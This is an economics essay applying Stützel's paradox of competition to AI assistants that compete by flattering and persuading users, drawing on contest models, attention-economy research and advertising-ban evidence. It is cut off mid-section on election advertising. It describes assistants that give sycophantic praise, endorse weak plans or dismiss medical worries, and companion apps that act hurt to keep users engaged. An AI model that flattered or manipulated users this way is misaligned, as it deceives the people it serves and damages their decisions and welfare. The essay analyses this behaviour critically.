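# When AI assistants compete by flattering and persuading users: what cancels out, what harm remains, and what limits follow

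## Stützel's advertising example and the question it raises about AI assistants

The German economist Wolfgang Stützel (1925–1987) coined the term "paradox of competition" for a situation in which a measure gives one competitor an advantage that disappears, or turns into a loss, when all competitors adopt it. The usual example is advertising. A detergent maker that advertises takes customers from its rivals, but when every maker advertises, they share the same total sales as before and also have to pay for their campaigns.

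Companies that offer AI assistants compete for customers too. An AI assistant is a conversational product that runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Examples include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner. A company can try to win users with an assistant that is more accurate or capable, or with one that flatters them, plays on their feelings or talks them into staying. If every company turned to flattery, their efforts might cancel out as the detergent campaigns do. Whether they would, and what harm would remain if they did, depends on how much of the advertising example applies to AI assistants.

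### Possible for each, impossible for all

Stützel set out the underlying reasoning early, in his editor's introduction to Lautenbach (1952), *Zins, Kredit und Produktion* ("Interest, Credit and Production"), a collection of papers by the economist Wilhelm Lautenbach. He was answering critics who thought that studies of single markets, added together, would explain a whole economy. He replied with a series of examples, each comparing what happens when one actor does something with what happens when everybody does it. A single business that expects prices to rise can run down its cash by buying more than it sells for a while. If all businesses try this, the money each one spends goes to other businesses, and their total cash hardly changes.

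In Stützel's foreign trade example, one country can export more than it imports, but all countries together cannot, because every export is another country's import. He considered two ways that all governments might try to achieve a surplus. Both fail, but they affect total trade differently. If all governments promote exports and leave imports free, total trade grows. If they all restrict imports, which he thought likelier and, sadly, the usual course of history, no country can raise its exports either, and total trade shrinks.

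In his later vocabulary, "any country can gain an export surplus by exporting more or importing less" is a partial sentence, a statement true of any single participant. "The sum of exports always equals the sum of imports" is a global sentence, true of all participants together. Both are correct, but it is a mistake to read the partial sentence as advice that everyone could follow successfully at the same time.

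A more everyday example shows why people get stuck. Schmidt (2012), in *Sparen* ("Saving"), quotes it from *Volkswirtschaftliche Saldenmechanik* (1978), Stützel's book on the arithmetic of balances in an economy. An audience sits in a hall and watches a show. The partial sentence is that any spectator who stands up sees more than they would if they alone stayed seated. The global sentence is that the audience as a whole cannot improve its view by standing. Stützel put a third statement between the two, about relative size, which is that a spectator gains only to the extent that the others raise their heads by less. Flassbeck (2000), a former assistant of Stützel's, writes in *Gesamtwirtschaftliche Paradoxa und moderne Wirtschaftspolitik* ("Macroeconomic Paradoxes and Modern Economic Policy") that Stützel was especially fond of a version with spectators at a procession.

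That partial sentence compares standing with being the only person seated, so it remains true after everyone in the hall has stood up. By then nobody sees better than at the start and everyone's legs hurt, but anyone who sits down alone sees even worse. Understanding the paradox doesn't remove this reason to remain standing.

### The detergent example and its premises

Stützel wrote a book about such cases, *Paradoxa der Geld- und Konkurrenzwirtschaft* (1979) ("Paradoxes of the Money and Competition Economy"), which goes back to his 1953 postdoctoral thesis. Most readers know the detergent example from later accounts of his theory. In his 1952 introduction, he makes the same kind of argument using debts, cash and exports, and doesn't mention advertising.

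In Stützel's example, households buy a steady amount of detergent because they have a steady amount of washing. One producer starts to advertise. Some households switch to its brand, so its sales rise at its competitors' expense, and its profits rise too if the extra sales bring in more than the campaign costs. The other producers see their sales fall and start advertising too. The households that switched now have as much reason to switch back or to switch again, and the producers end up with roughly the shares they had before. Total sales are unchanged, but each producer's profits have fallen by about the cost of its campaign. No producer can stop advertising alone without losing sales to the others.

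Unlike the export case, the detergent example depends on an assumption about customers, namely that advertising by all producers leaves total detergent sales unchanged. This assumption could be false, since advertising does increase total demand for some real products, whereas the global sentence about exports is bookkeeping and cannot be false. The only part of the detergent example that is true by arithmetic is that the producers cannot all increase their market shares, because the shares add up to 100 percent. Stützel traced paradoxes of this kind to the fact that demand for one seller's goods reacts more strongly than demand for the goods of all sellers together. The size of this difference varies from market to market.

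The example depends on four premises: the total is fixed, a firm that uses the measure alone gains share, its rivals can match the measure, and the firms bear the cost.

Each premise matters for a different reason. If the total can grow, the producers may all gain from advertising, and the paradox disappears for them. If advertising wins no customers even for a lone advertiser, it wastes money, and the producers should find this out and stop. If rivals cannot copy the campaign, the first advertiser has an ordinary lasting advantage. The premise about cost differs from the others because it determines who has reason to complain. Detergent makers pay for their advertising out of their own profits, and they know they would be better off if all of them stopped.

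### How an assistant comes to please its users

Before testing the premises on AI assistants, it helps to know where an assistant's flattery comes from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The model can then write fluently but has no consistent way of responding to users, so developers train it further on feedback. In the standard method, people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that the reward model scores its answers higher. They also use other AI models to grade answers against written guidelines.

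Users also supply signals when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, ask for a new answer, abandon a conversation, or come back the next day. A company can use these signals to train the assistant and to choose between versions of it. To compare two versions, it can randomly assign users to the old or new one and measure how much each group uses the product.

This process can produce flattery without anyone asking for it. A rater may well prefer praise of their own poem, or agreement with their own opinion, to criticism. The rater also scores the answer long before anyone could tell whether its advice was good. If enough raters share this preference, the reward model learns it and training strengthens it. The result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or support the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Praising a good essay is therefore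 not sycophancy, and neither is being kind about a bad one while saying what is wrong with it.

Companies have a commercial interest in engagement, their measure of how often, how long and how loyally people use a product. The strength of that interest depends on how the company earns its money. A company that sells advertising space next to or inside conversations earns more the longer people talk. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription earns nothing from an extra hour and has to pay for the computing, but it earns a great deal from a subscriber who does not cancel. Many companies offer a free version and hope that regular users will upgrade. High engagement does not prove manipulation, because people also return to a tool that works, and usage figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

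Sycophancy differs from persuasion. A sycophantic assistant shifts its answer towards what the user already thinks or wants to hear. A persuasive assistant shifts the user towards a goal held by the company, an advertiser, a political campaign or the user. If someone asks about their plan to open a café, a sycophantic assistant calls the plan excellent, while a persuasive one gets them to buy a sponsor's accounting software. An assistant that talks a smoker into quitting at the smoker's own request is also persuasive, but few people would object to it.

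Flattery and persuasion often work together. Someone who has enjoyed an assistant's praise may be readier to take its recommendations, and a companion app that acts hurt when the user says goodbye is using emotion to persuade the user to stay. But competition can affect the two differently. Rival persuaders may want opposite things from the same person, as two candidates for one office do, while competing flatterers all tell the person with the café plan that it is excellent.

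### The premises applied to assistants

In this contest, persuasive intensity corresponds to advertising spending. It is how strongly an assistant uses flattery, emotional pull or persuasion to win or keep users. The four premises then become claims about what happens when companies raise this intensity, and some seem safer to assume than others.

The claim that the total is fixed holds for detergent, because advertising doesn't make people wash more clothes. But people can spend more hours talking to AI assistants, and take those hours from search engines, television, colleagues, friends or sleep. Economists call it business stealing when one company gains users or attention at a rival's expense and the total stays the same, and market expansion when the total grows, such as the hours people spend with assistants of all brands. Detergent advertising in Stützel's example is pure business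 stealing. A contest in warmth and flattery could well be partly market expansion, in which case the companies would all gain from it and the paradox would not arise. The total could also fall, if people learned to distrust every assistant. Stützel's two roads in foreign trade show that the same competition for advantage can leave the total larger or smaller, and we can't infer which from the fact that no competitor gained an advantage.

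The training process provides less evidence than it seems to about whether flattery wins market share. Raters who prefer a flattering answer show what they like at that moment, but market share depends on which assistant people later use and pay for. A programmer may enjoy hearing that their code is elegant and still switch to the assistant that finds the bug. It is plausible that flattery helps a companion app more than a coding tool, because pleasant company is most of what the companion app's customers are buying.

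Flassbeck draws a distinction that limits this premise. When a firm only cuts its spending on travel and entertainment, other firms lose that income, and firms as a whole are no better off. When a firm finds a better way to combine labour and machines, prices fall and people have more to spend, and this gain remains after the firm loses its lead. Much of the competition between AI companies is productive in this way. If one company builds an assistant that makes fewer errors and the others copy the improvement, the company loses its lead but users still have better assistants. The paradox is a risk only when a measure offers little besides a head start. Flattery seems to be such a measure, though a user who simply enjoys it would disagree, and that enjoyment has to count for something.

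The premise that rivals can match the measure is probably the safest of the four. Flattery needs no patent or rare skill, and companies that train on similar kinds of feedback may arrive at it without copying anyone. But rivals may match it too late to win users back. A detergent buyer chooses again every few weeks and loses nothing by switching, while a person who has talked to one companion app for a year has a shared history with it that a rival's equally warm product lacks. If this attachment keeps users from switching, a short head start could become a lasting one, and market shares would not return to where they began.

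The premise about cost fits AI assistants least well. A warm, approving reply takes about as much computing as a cool, critical one, so a company can make its assistant more persuasive without spending anything like an advertising budget. The user may lose a good deal by putting savings into a café plan that nobody questioned, dismissing a medical worry too soon after an agreeable answer, or spending evenings with an app that is good at keeping people from leaving. None of these losses appear in the company's accounts unless the user leaves or sues.

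If every assistant flatters equally and no company gains customers by it, the flattery cancels out for the companies but not for the users, who each now have a flattering assistant, whichever brand they picked. In another textbook case of the paradox, all shops stay open two hours longer. The shops divide the same sales and pay more wages, but shoppers get the longer hours. Flattery may do the reverse, leaving users worse off at little expense to the companies.

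The companies' motives also differ. Detergent makers who understand their situation have a reason to want a truce, because a maker that stops advertising saves its campaign budget, whatever happens to its market share. AI companies may have no such reason. If training on ratings has made a company's assistant flattering, the company has to spend effort to remove the flattery, and it saves almost nothing by doing so.

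## What can cancel out: market share, beliefs and welfare

When every company's assistant flatters, the claim that "it all cancels out" can mean that market shares return to where they were, that users end up believing what they would have believed without the flattery, or that nobody is worse off than if all the companies had held back. In the detergent example, market shares return to where they were, but the producers are worse off by the cost of their campaigns.

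Market shares can return to their old level while users' beliefs do not. Suppose two assistants have a thousand users each, and both start to praise every business plan. A hundred users of each switch to the other, so each has a thousand again. People with weak plans now think better of them, and switching does nothing to correct this. Users may correct some of it themselves by discounting praise they expect to hear. But in the simulations of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), users who suspect flattery still sometimes spiral into false beliefs, though far less often than users who don't. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that if users mostly check the answers that surprise them, a company may do best with sycophantic answers even when users know its policy. Slants could also offset each other when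 rival assistants pull the same person in opposite directions, and a theorem on competing misaligned assistants gives conditions for this.

Users' welfare can suffer even if they believe nothing false. A companion app can keep someone talking until two in the morning without changing their mind about anything, and they may know they should be asleep. Stable market shares therefore show very little beyond how the companies are doing against each other.

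### Two companies and 100 units of attention

This example uses invented numbers to separate the contest for users from the question of who bears its costs. Companies A and B compete for attention worth 100 in total, and split it equally if they behave alike. If only one company "pushes", meaning that it raises persuasive intensity, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. The table gives A's payoff and then B's, under three assumptions about costs and total attention.

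| What the companies do | Each company pays 10 to push | Users bear the cost | Users bear the cost, and attention grows to 120 if both push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Only A pushes | 60 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| Both push | 40 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 60 |

When companies pay for pushing, they face a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A earns 50 by holding back too and 60 by pushing. If B pushes, A earns 30 by holding back and 40 by pushing. Pushing earns A 10 more either way, and the same is true for B, so both push and each earns 40 instead of 50. Pushing brings a company 20 more units of attention, so the dilemma exists only while pushing costs less than 20. If it cost more, neither company would push. An agreement to hold back would earn each company 10 more, but either could gain another 10 by breaking it.

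Now suppose that users bear the loss instead, and that each unit of attention they give to a pushing assistant leaves them 0.2 worse off through bad decisions or lost evenings. When both companies push, their effects on market share cancel exactly, and each company is back at 50. Users bear the whole loss of 20, which is what the two companies lost between them when they paid for pushing themselves. The reward for pushing alone has doubled, from 10 to 20, and the race costs the companies nothing. They have no strong reason to oppose a truce, since they would also earn 50 under it, but they have no reason to spend money negotiating or policing one.

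With the same numbers, one company can do little alone to protect users. If A pushes and B holds back, users lose 14, because A has 70 units of their attention. If B pushes too, they lose 20. By holding back, B spares users a loss of 6 and gives up 20 in income.

If total attention grows to 120 when both push, the companies earn 60 each and prefer competing this way to mutual restraint, so both have a reason to resist a limit. At the same rate of harm, users lose 24, and they also spend 20 units of attention that would have gone to something else. That may be a further loss if they gave up time with a friend, but it is no great loss if they gave up bad television.

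The companies gain in this case because they spend nothing on persuasion. If each had to spend 10, growth to 120 would only bring it back to the 50 it started with. The paradox of competition disappears for the companies once the extra attention is worth more than their combined spending on persuasion. A company whose assistant flatters at almost no expense therefore needs only slightly longer conversations to gain, whereas detergent makers with large campaign budgets would need people to do a lot more washing.

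### How hard each company pushes

A company usually chooses how hard to push, not only whether to push. Economists model such choices as contests, in which rivals spend effort to win a prize or part of one. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys this work. In the best-known version, which goes back to Gordon Tullock, company i chooses an intensity xᵢ and receives the share xᵢ/Σx of a prize V, where Σx is the sum of all the companies' intensities. Each unit of intensity costs the company c. If every company doubles its intensity, all shares stay the same, so the model assumes from the start that shares cancel. We can then use it to calculate how much effort the companies spend without changing their shares.

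Company i's profit is V·xᵢ/Σx − c·xᵢ, and it pushes harder as long as one more unit of intensity brings in more than c. If its rivals' intensities add up to R, one more unit brings in V·R/(Σx)². When n identical companies all choose the same intensity x, R equals (n − 1)x and Σx equals nx. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = c, and therefore

x* = V(n − 1)/(cn²).

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing its own intensity while the others keep theirs. Corchón proves that there is only one equilibrium when the companies are identical.

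With V = 100 and c = 1, each of two companies chooses an intensity of 25. If one raised its intensity to 30 while the other stayed at 25, it would gain 4.5 more attention at an extra cost of 5. If it went down to 20 instead, it would save 5 but lose 5.6 in attention. Low intensities don't last, because if both companies were at 5, either could go up to 10 and gain almost 17 at an extra cost of 5.

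| Number of companies | Cost per unit, c | Intensity of each | Total intensity | Spending of each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 | 18.75 | 75 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |

Halving the unit cost doubles intensity and leaves spending unchanged. The companies' accounts would show no difference, but each user's assistant would flatter twice as hard. This matters for AI because flattery is so cheap to produce. The unit cost c is still above zero, since it includes the other costs of flattering or persuading users, such as legal risk and the loss of customers who leave after bad advice. But as c approaches zero, the formula gives ever higher intensities, so any limit has to come from outside the formula.

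How strongly flattery sways users matters just as much. In a more general version of the model, each company's intensity counts as xᵢ raised to a power ε between 0 and 1, and the equilibrium intensity becomes εV(n − 1)/(cn²). With ε = 1, this is the formula above. If flattery sways users only weakly, with ε = 0.2, each of two companies chooses 5 instead of 25. With ε = 0, flattery wins no users, so no company uses it.

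The prize can also grow with total effort, as in the last column of the payoff table. Ridlon (2014), in *Does Manufacturer Advertising Crowd-In or Crowd-Out Retailer Advertising?*, studies such a contest, where total advertising sets the size of the market and relative advertising divides it among retailers. Corchón models this growth by adding an amount a to the prize for every unit of effort. In the simple contest above, each company then receives the growth that its own effort creates, so market expansion works like a cut in the unit cost from c to c − a. Take two companies with c = 1 and a = 0.5. Each raises its intensity from 25 to 50, and total attention grows from 100 to 150. Each company receives 75 and spends 50 on pushing, which leaves it with 25, the same as without growth, while users face twice the intensity.

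That result differs from the payoff table, where growth left the companies richer, again because of who pays. As long as a is smaller than c, a unit of pushing costs the companies more than it adds to the market, so they would be better off under mutual restraint. If a is larger than c, pushing earns a company more than it costs even if it takes no users from rivals, and each company would push without limit. Corchón rules this case out by assumption so that the contest has a solution. It is harder to rule out for assistants, because c may be very small.

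Adding competitors can help some users and hurt others. With four companies instead of two, each assistant's intensity falls from 25 to 18.75, because each company gains less from one more unit of effort. Someone who uses a single assistant is better off. But total intensity rises from 50 to 75, and a person with accounts at all four companies may feel the total, depending on the tactic. If they divide an hour of conversation equally among the four assistants, the flattery they hear in that hour is at the milder level. Reminders, offers and messages asking them to come back add up, since each company sends its own whether or not they use its assistant that day.

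Under the share formula, if one company closes, its users move to the remaining companies in proportion to their existing shares. Corchón calls an assumption behind this debatable, and for AI assistants it is doubtful. Someone who has lost a companion app is more likely to look for another companion than for a coding tool, however popular the coding tool is. Companies probably compete harder with makers of similar products, and less with makers of different ones, than the formula implies.

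### Where users stop the race

Suppose users enjoy flattery more as it rises to an intensity of 30, but leave if it goes higher. With two companies and c = 1, nothing changes, because the companies stop at 25 anyway. With c = 0.5, they would otherwise go to 50, but they stop at 30 because going further would drive their users to the rival. If the cost falls again, they stay at 30 for the same reason.

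That level is safe only to the extent that what users like is good for them. People can leave over flattery that embarrasses them or advice that fails quickly. But the café owner may need two years to find out that the plan was bad, and may then blame the location. If harm begins at an intensity of 10 and users start to leave at 30, competition pushes every assistant to 30. A company that stopped at 10 would lose users to its rivals, even though its product was better for them.

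*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses food at a party to distinguish what people consume from what they want. If a host keeps refilling a bowl of chips, guests will eat more than they wanted to, while constantly refilling a salad bowl does no harm. A well-meaning platform that goes by what people consume can serve chips while believing it serves salad. On this account, it would be just as wrong to treat everything that appeals to impulse as harmful. Some of the warmth that keeps people with an assistant may be something they actually want.

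Switching also protects users less when all assistants flatter equally, because there is no less flattering one to switch to. If every company has set flattery at 30 to suit the majority, a user who would prefer 10 can only put up with it or stop using assistants.

### When more competition makes things worse

*Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a review of research on interfaces that exploit users, finds that scholars disagree about how competition affects manipulative design. Some blame a lack of competition, because users of a dominant platform have no alternative. Others blame fierce competition, because companies that exploit their customers' weaknesses will displace those that don't.

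Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, built a model in which either side can be right, depending on how scarce attention is. Each platform offers a free service, earns income from the attention it receives, and chooses how addictive to make the service. By definition, a more addictive platform is less worth joining, but each further minute on it is more tempting to someone who has joined. A single user sees how addictive each platform is, decides which ones to join, and then divides limited attention among them.

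Competition can make platforms less addictive or more so. A user with a good alternative can refuse to join an addictive platform, which gives each platform a reason to be less addictive. But once the user has joined several, each can take minutes from the others by being the most tempting. If the user has little time and would spend all of it online anyway, a monopolist gains nothing from addictiveness and chooses none. Two competing platforms still compete for those fixed minutes, so they choose more addictiveness and the user is worse off. If the user has plenty of time, a monopolist raises addictiveness until the service is barely worth joining. Competitors choose no more addictiveness than the monopolist, and usually less, because the user could refuse to join.

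Ichihashi and Kim's example gives a sense of the size of these effects. A user who spends an amount of attention a on a platform with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d), and each unit of attention subtracts 0.5 from the user's welfare.

| Attention available | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's net benefit, one platform | User's net benefit, two platforms |
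|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |

With 0.6 units to spend, the user loses about a quarter of the net benefit when a second platform arrives, even though a second service has some value in itself. With 1 unit to spend, the user gets a net benefit only because there is a second platform.

Two further results closely match the first two columns of the payoff table. When total attention is fixed and addictiveness costs the platforms nothing, they could all reduce it together and help the user without changing their profits. But they have no reason to do so, and each has a reason not to go first. When addictiveness is expensive enough to produce, the platforms choose so much of it that a common cap would raise every platform's profit. So an industry has an interest in regulating itself only if its tactics cost it something. Ichihashi and Kim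 liken the platforms to herders who overgraze a common pasture, although users, unlike a pasture, can leave.

In the model, all the harm from competition comes from users who divide their time between platforms. If people could join only one, they would choose the least addictive, and competition would bring addictiveness down to zero. This is reassuring for people who use a single assistant, but only if they can see before signing up how much it will flatter them. Users can spot an infinite scroll or a stream of notifications within a day. Sycophancy is harder to see, because an answer that agrees with the user looks much like an answer that is right. If users can't tell how sycophantic an assistant is, they can't reject it for that reason, and competition no longer keeps addictiveness down.

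The model also assumes that users never find addictiveness attractive when deciding whether to join. This fits flattery badly, since a person may choose an assistant because it is warm and approving. Ichihashi and Kim also consider a feature that makes a service both more attractive to join and harder to stop using. Competition then leads to more of that feature, which they count as an improvement in quality because, in their model, whatever attracts a well-informed user is good for that user. Whether this is true of flattery is in dispute.

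If addictiveness costs nothing to produce, their finding that two platforms can be worse than one depends on assuming that a monopolist picks the milder design whenever both designs would earn it the same. If it picked the harsher one instead, the user would be left with nothing, and competition would always help. If addictiveness costs even a little, the finding holds without this assumption.

In the model, platforms choose zero addictiveness if their only revenue is a fee that does not depend on attention. Users can still be worse off than with free, addictive services, because the fees may reduce their welfare more than the addictiveness did. The fee in the model is a single payment for joining, so there are no renewals that flattery could help to win. Monthly subscriptions do have renewals, so they probably would not remove the incentive as completely.

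A limit on users' total time can reduce addictiveness by leaving platforms less extra time to win, but it never eliminates addictiveness while platforms compete for the time that remains. One user's limit doesn't change how a platform designs its service, so in the model everyone keeps the maximum time, although all would gain if everyone cut back. Stützel's distinction therefore applies to users as well as companies.

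### How one company responds to addictive rivals

In the contest model, a company pushes to win its rivals' users. A company may also push to keep its own users from leaving for good. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, where an app's best policy becomes more addictive when its rivals' policies do. They call the app Instagram, though the numbers are invented. A user with moderate interest opens it on 60 percent of days, and a user with high interest, whom they call addicted, opens it on 90 percent. The app has to give up income at the start to raise the user's interest from moderate to high.

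At first, with future income discounted, keeping the user moderately interested is worth 12.4 to the app and making them addicted is worth 12.1, so the app keeps them moderately interested. Then its rivals become more addictive. A user who skips a day is now only half as likely as before to return the next day, because a rival may have drawn them away. Moderate interest is now worth about 9.4 and addiction about 10.7, so the app switches to the addictive policy, and the user opens it on more than 80 percent of days instead of 60. The app earns less than it did before its rivals changed, but more than if it had kept its old policy.

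The example shows that such a response is possible, but not that a whole market would escalate. Calvano and colleagues take the rivals' behaviour as given and work out one app's best reply, with numbers chosen so that the two policies start out almost level. The word "addictive" could also mislead, because the mathematics doesn't distinguish a user who can't stop from one who is happy with the service. The app raises the user's interest by giving up revenue, for instance by showing fewer ads, and elsewhere in the same paper the quantity that rises is the user's satisfaction. An AI company that feared losing users to a clingy rival could respond with a clingy assistant or a better one, and the two responses would look the same in the model.

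### Whether users can tell good from bad

Competition can serve users well if they can recognise quality and choose by it. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), providers compete for users by the accuracy of their predictions, and users do better when there are more providers. In one set of simulations, five providers were enough to maximise user welfare. But *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites work in which each provider's predictions improve and society as a whole is still worse off. This can happen when all providers make accurate predictions for the same people, which leaves everyone else with no better provider to switch to.

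Choosing by quality takes effort, and Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, ask what happens when it takes too much. Their providers either pay to produce good content or produce poor content at no extra cost, and earn the same for each view. Their users either pay a cost to pick out the good items or take whatever comes. Strategies that pay better become more common over time. If m is the number of items, σ the fraction of them that a user has time for, and b the extra benefit of a good item over a poor one, then good content and selective users both disappear, whatever the starting point, when

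mσ(1 − σ)b is less than the cost of being selective.

In one of their examples there are 20 items, users have time for half of them, and a good item is worth 1 more than a poor one. The left side is 5, but being selective lowers a user's payoff by 10, so users stop selecting and providers stop making an effort. In another example a good item is worth 3 more and being selective lowers the payoff by only 2. The left side is 15, and good content survives alongside poor content. The condition does not include what providers earn per view. Higher pay can increase the amount of good content once users are selective, but it cannot make being selective worthwhile for them.

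Flattery works against users on both sides of this inequality. To find out whether an assistant's praise is deserved, they have to check it somewhere else, which makes being selective harder. And the extra benefit of an honest answer may not show for years, so they underrate it when they choose. Chujyo and colleagues also find that the state with no good content and no selective users is stable even when selection would be worthwhile, since nobody gains by searching for good content when there is none. A market for assistants that had reached that state might stay there even after checking became easy, unless a fair number of companies and users changed their behavior at about the same time.

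## When advertising cancels out and when it enlarges the market

In the detergent example, Stützel assumes that total sales stay the same. Economists have tested this assumption in real markets by comparing similar people who saw different amounts of advertising or by studying what happened after an advertising ban. Some campaigns roughly cancel out, but others bring in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, so banning them can cost an industry more than it saves.

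### What an advertisement changes

An informative advertisement tells people that a product exists, what it costs or what it does, which saves them the trouble of finding out. A persuasive one changes their tastes, so that they want the brand more and care less about its price. In *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2016) also describe a view in which people value the advertising itself as part of what they buy. For example, a well-advertised pair of trainers may carry more prestige. In a 2017 summary for the Toulouse School of Economics, they point out that persuasion and added prestige can have the same effect on sales. Sales figures therefore can't show whether the buyer is better off.

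Combative advertising, which Dubois and colleagues call predatory, takes customers from rival brands. Cooperative advertising raises rivals' sales too, though the advertiser usually doesn't want this. Either kind can be informative or persuasive. A supermarket that truthfully advertises cheap milk may only draw shoppers from the supermarket next door, whose own advertising can cancel the effect. A commercial that shows nothing but a cold drink may enlarge the market by making people thirsty for any brand.

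### A truce imposed by law

The US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising resembles a truce between competing advertisers, enforced by the government. President Nixon signed the law in April 1970, and cigarette commercials left television and radio on January 2, 1971. If the commercials had only moved smokers from one brand to another, the companies should have kept their sales and saved what they spent on the commercials. Sales did hold up, and even rose at first, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, while some television networks reported losing up to half of their advertising revenue.

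*The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports that advertising had no significant effect on the demand for cigarettes, either before or after the ban. This fits the assumption that total demand is fixed. But the companies moved their advertising spending to print instead of saving it. Dubois and colleagues cite research by Qi that links the partial ban to an increase in cigarette advertising. A ban that covers only television leaves companies free to keep competing in magazines.

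The rise in sales is weaker evidence than it seems, because anti-smoking advertisements went off the air along with the cigarette commercials. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* explains that in the three years before the ban, broadcasters had to run one anti-smoking advertisement for every four that promoted smoking. The cigarette commercials may well have recruited smokers while the opposing messages put others off. If so, removing both could leave sales level even though each had an effect. A 1979 commentary in the magazine *Regulation* treats the ban as a case of an industry using regulation for its own ends.

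The ban probably also made it harder for new brands to compete. Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, found that smokers became more loyal to their usual brand afterwards because they no longer heard about new ones and tried them. Eckard, whom Dubois and colleagues also cite, found that the largest companies gained market share. Findings on profits are mixed, though some studies show a significant rise. If profits did rise, the companies may have gained from weaker competition as well as from lower advertising spending. The detergent example includes only the saving on advertising.

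How much smokers gained from the advertising ban depends on prices, and the evidence on prices conflicts. Holak and Reddy found that smokers became more sensitive to price, which should push prices down. *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* argues instead that the ban weakened competition, which let companies raise prices, and that people smoked less as a result. On that account, smokers' health improved, but they paid more for each cigarette.

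A ban on advertising can also increase consumption. In a model by the economist Motta, advertising makes similar products seem different, which lets companies charge more. A ban lowers prices, and people buy more in total if the advertising had attracted few new buyers. Motta expects this mainly in mature industries that sell similar goods with persuasive advertising, a description that would fit detergent well.

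### When advertising brings in new sales

Dubois and colleagues studied crisps advertising in Britain in 2009 and 2010, using records of about 145,000 television advertisements, the purchases of about 2,500 households, and what those households said they watched. Households that watched the soap opera *Coronation Street*, on a commercial channel, saw crisps advertisements during the programme, while those that watched *EastEnders* on the BBC, which carries no advertising, did not. They estimated how purchases changed as exposure rose and fell differently across similar households, and then simulated a ban on crisps advertising.

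If advertising were banned and prices stayed the same, people would buy about 15 percent fewer crisps. But advertising had made buyers less sensitive to price, so without it the makers would compete harder on price. Prices would fall by 4 percent on average, and the drop in sales would shrink to about 10 percent. The price cuts Motta describes would therefore offset only part of the drop. If the ban had reduced sales by only 3 or 4 percent at unchanged prices, similar price cuts might have left people buying more crisps than before.

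Some crisps advertising took sales from rival brands and some increased them, but overall it enlarged the market, so the industry would lose if the makers agreed to stop advertising. British crisps sales came to about £1.2 billion a year. Selling a tenth less at prices 4 percent lower would reduce that by about £160 million, while ending television advertising would save only about £19 million a year. The makers and shops would also avoid the cost of producing and selling the crisps no longer sold, but those crisps had brought in only £120 million at the old prices. Unless they had been selling at a loss, the total savings would be less than the lost revenue.

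Buyers would eat fewer crisps and pay less for them, but those who gave up crisps would switch to other junk food more often than to healthier snacks. So part of the apparent growth in the crisps market is sales taken from chocolate and cakes. A commercial can therefore raise total crisps sales, which matter to a crisps maker, much more than it raises total junk food consumption, which matters to a doctor.

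The effect on diet also looks small for cola. Abi-Rafeh, Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Sin Taxes and Advertising Restrictions in a Dynamic Equilibrium*, estimate that a British ban on advertising sugary colas would reduce the sugar people get from drinks by 2.7 percent. They also estimate that a 10 percent increase in advertising for regular Coke raises demand for it by about 1.2 percent, for Diet Coke by 0.5 percent and for regular Pepsi by 0.2 percent. Pepsi gains a little, but most of the benefit stays with Coca-Cola.

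Advertising one antidepressant mostly increases prescriptions for its rivals. Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, compared neighbouring US counties on opposite sides of the border between two television markets, where residents are similar but see different local commercials. An extra dollar of Zoloft advertising per 100 people led to about 70,000 more antidepressant prescriptions in the same month, of which only about 20,000 were for Zoloft. The commercials are mostly about depression, how the drug works and its side effects, so a viewer may remember the illness but not the brand, and a doctor then decides which drug to prescribe.

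Antidepressant makers have the opposite problem from detergent makers. Zoloft's maker pays for the whole commercial but gets less than a third of the new prescriptions, so it has a reason to advertise less than would be best for the industry. In Shapiro's simulation, a cooperative of all the makers would advertise almost four times as much as competing companies do, raising total sales by 18 percent and profits by 14 percent. He treats these figures as an upper limit because the simulation assumes that competing companies take full advantage of each other's advertising. In practice, companies cut their own spending by only about three cents for each extra dollar their rivals spent.

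An agreement among these companies would therefore bring the public more advertising, and patients might benefit. Shapiro (2022) found in *Promoting Wellness* that 10 percent more antidepressant advertising led to 0.3 percent more new prescriptions, worth $32 million, and was followed by a fall in work absence worth about $770 million. He found no increase in adverse effects. Insurance pays for many of the prescriptions, so patients bear only part of the cost. Market expansion can help or harm the people it brings in, and we can't tell which from a count of sales or hours.

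### A steady total with different people in it

Elections come closest to a contest with a fixed total, since only one candidate can win. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) used the same kind of border comparison for the US presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. For example, Fayette and Shelby are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with similar incomes. In the 60 days before the 2008 election, stations in Fayette's television market broadcast thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's broadcast fewer than twenty.

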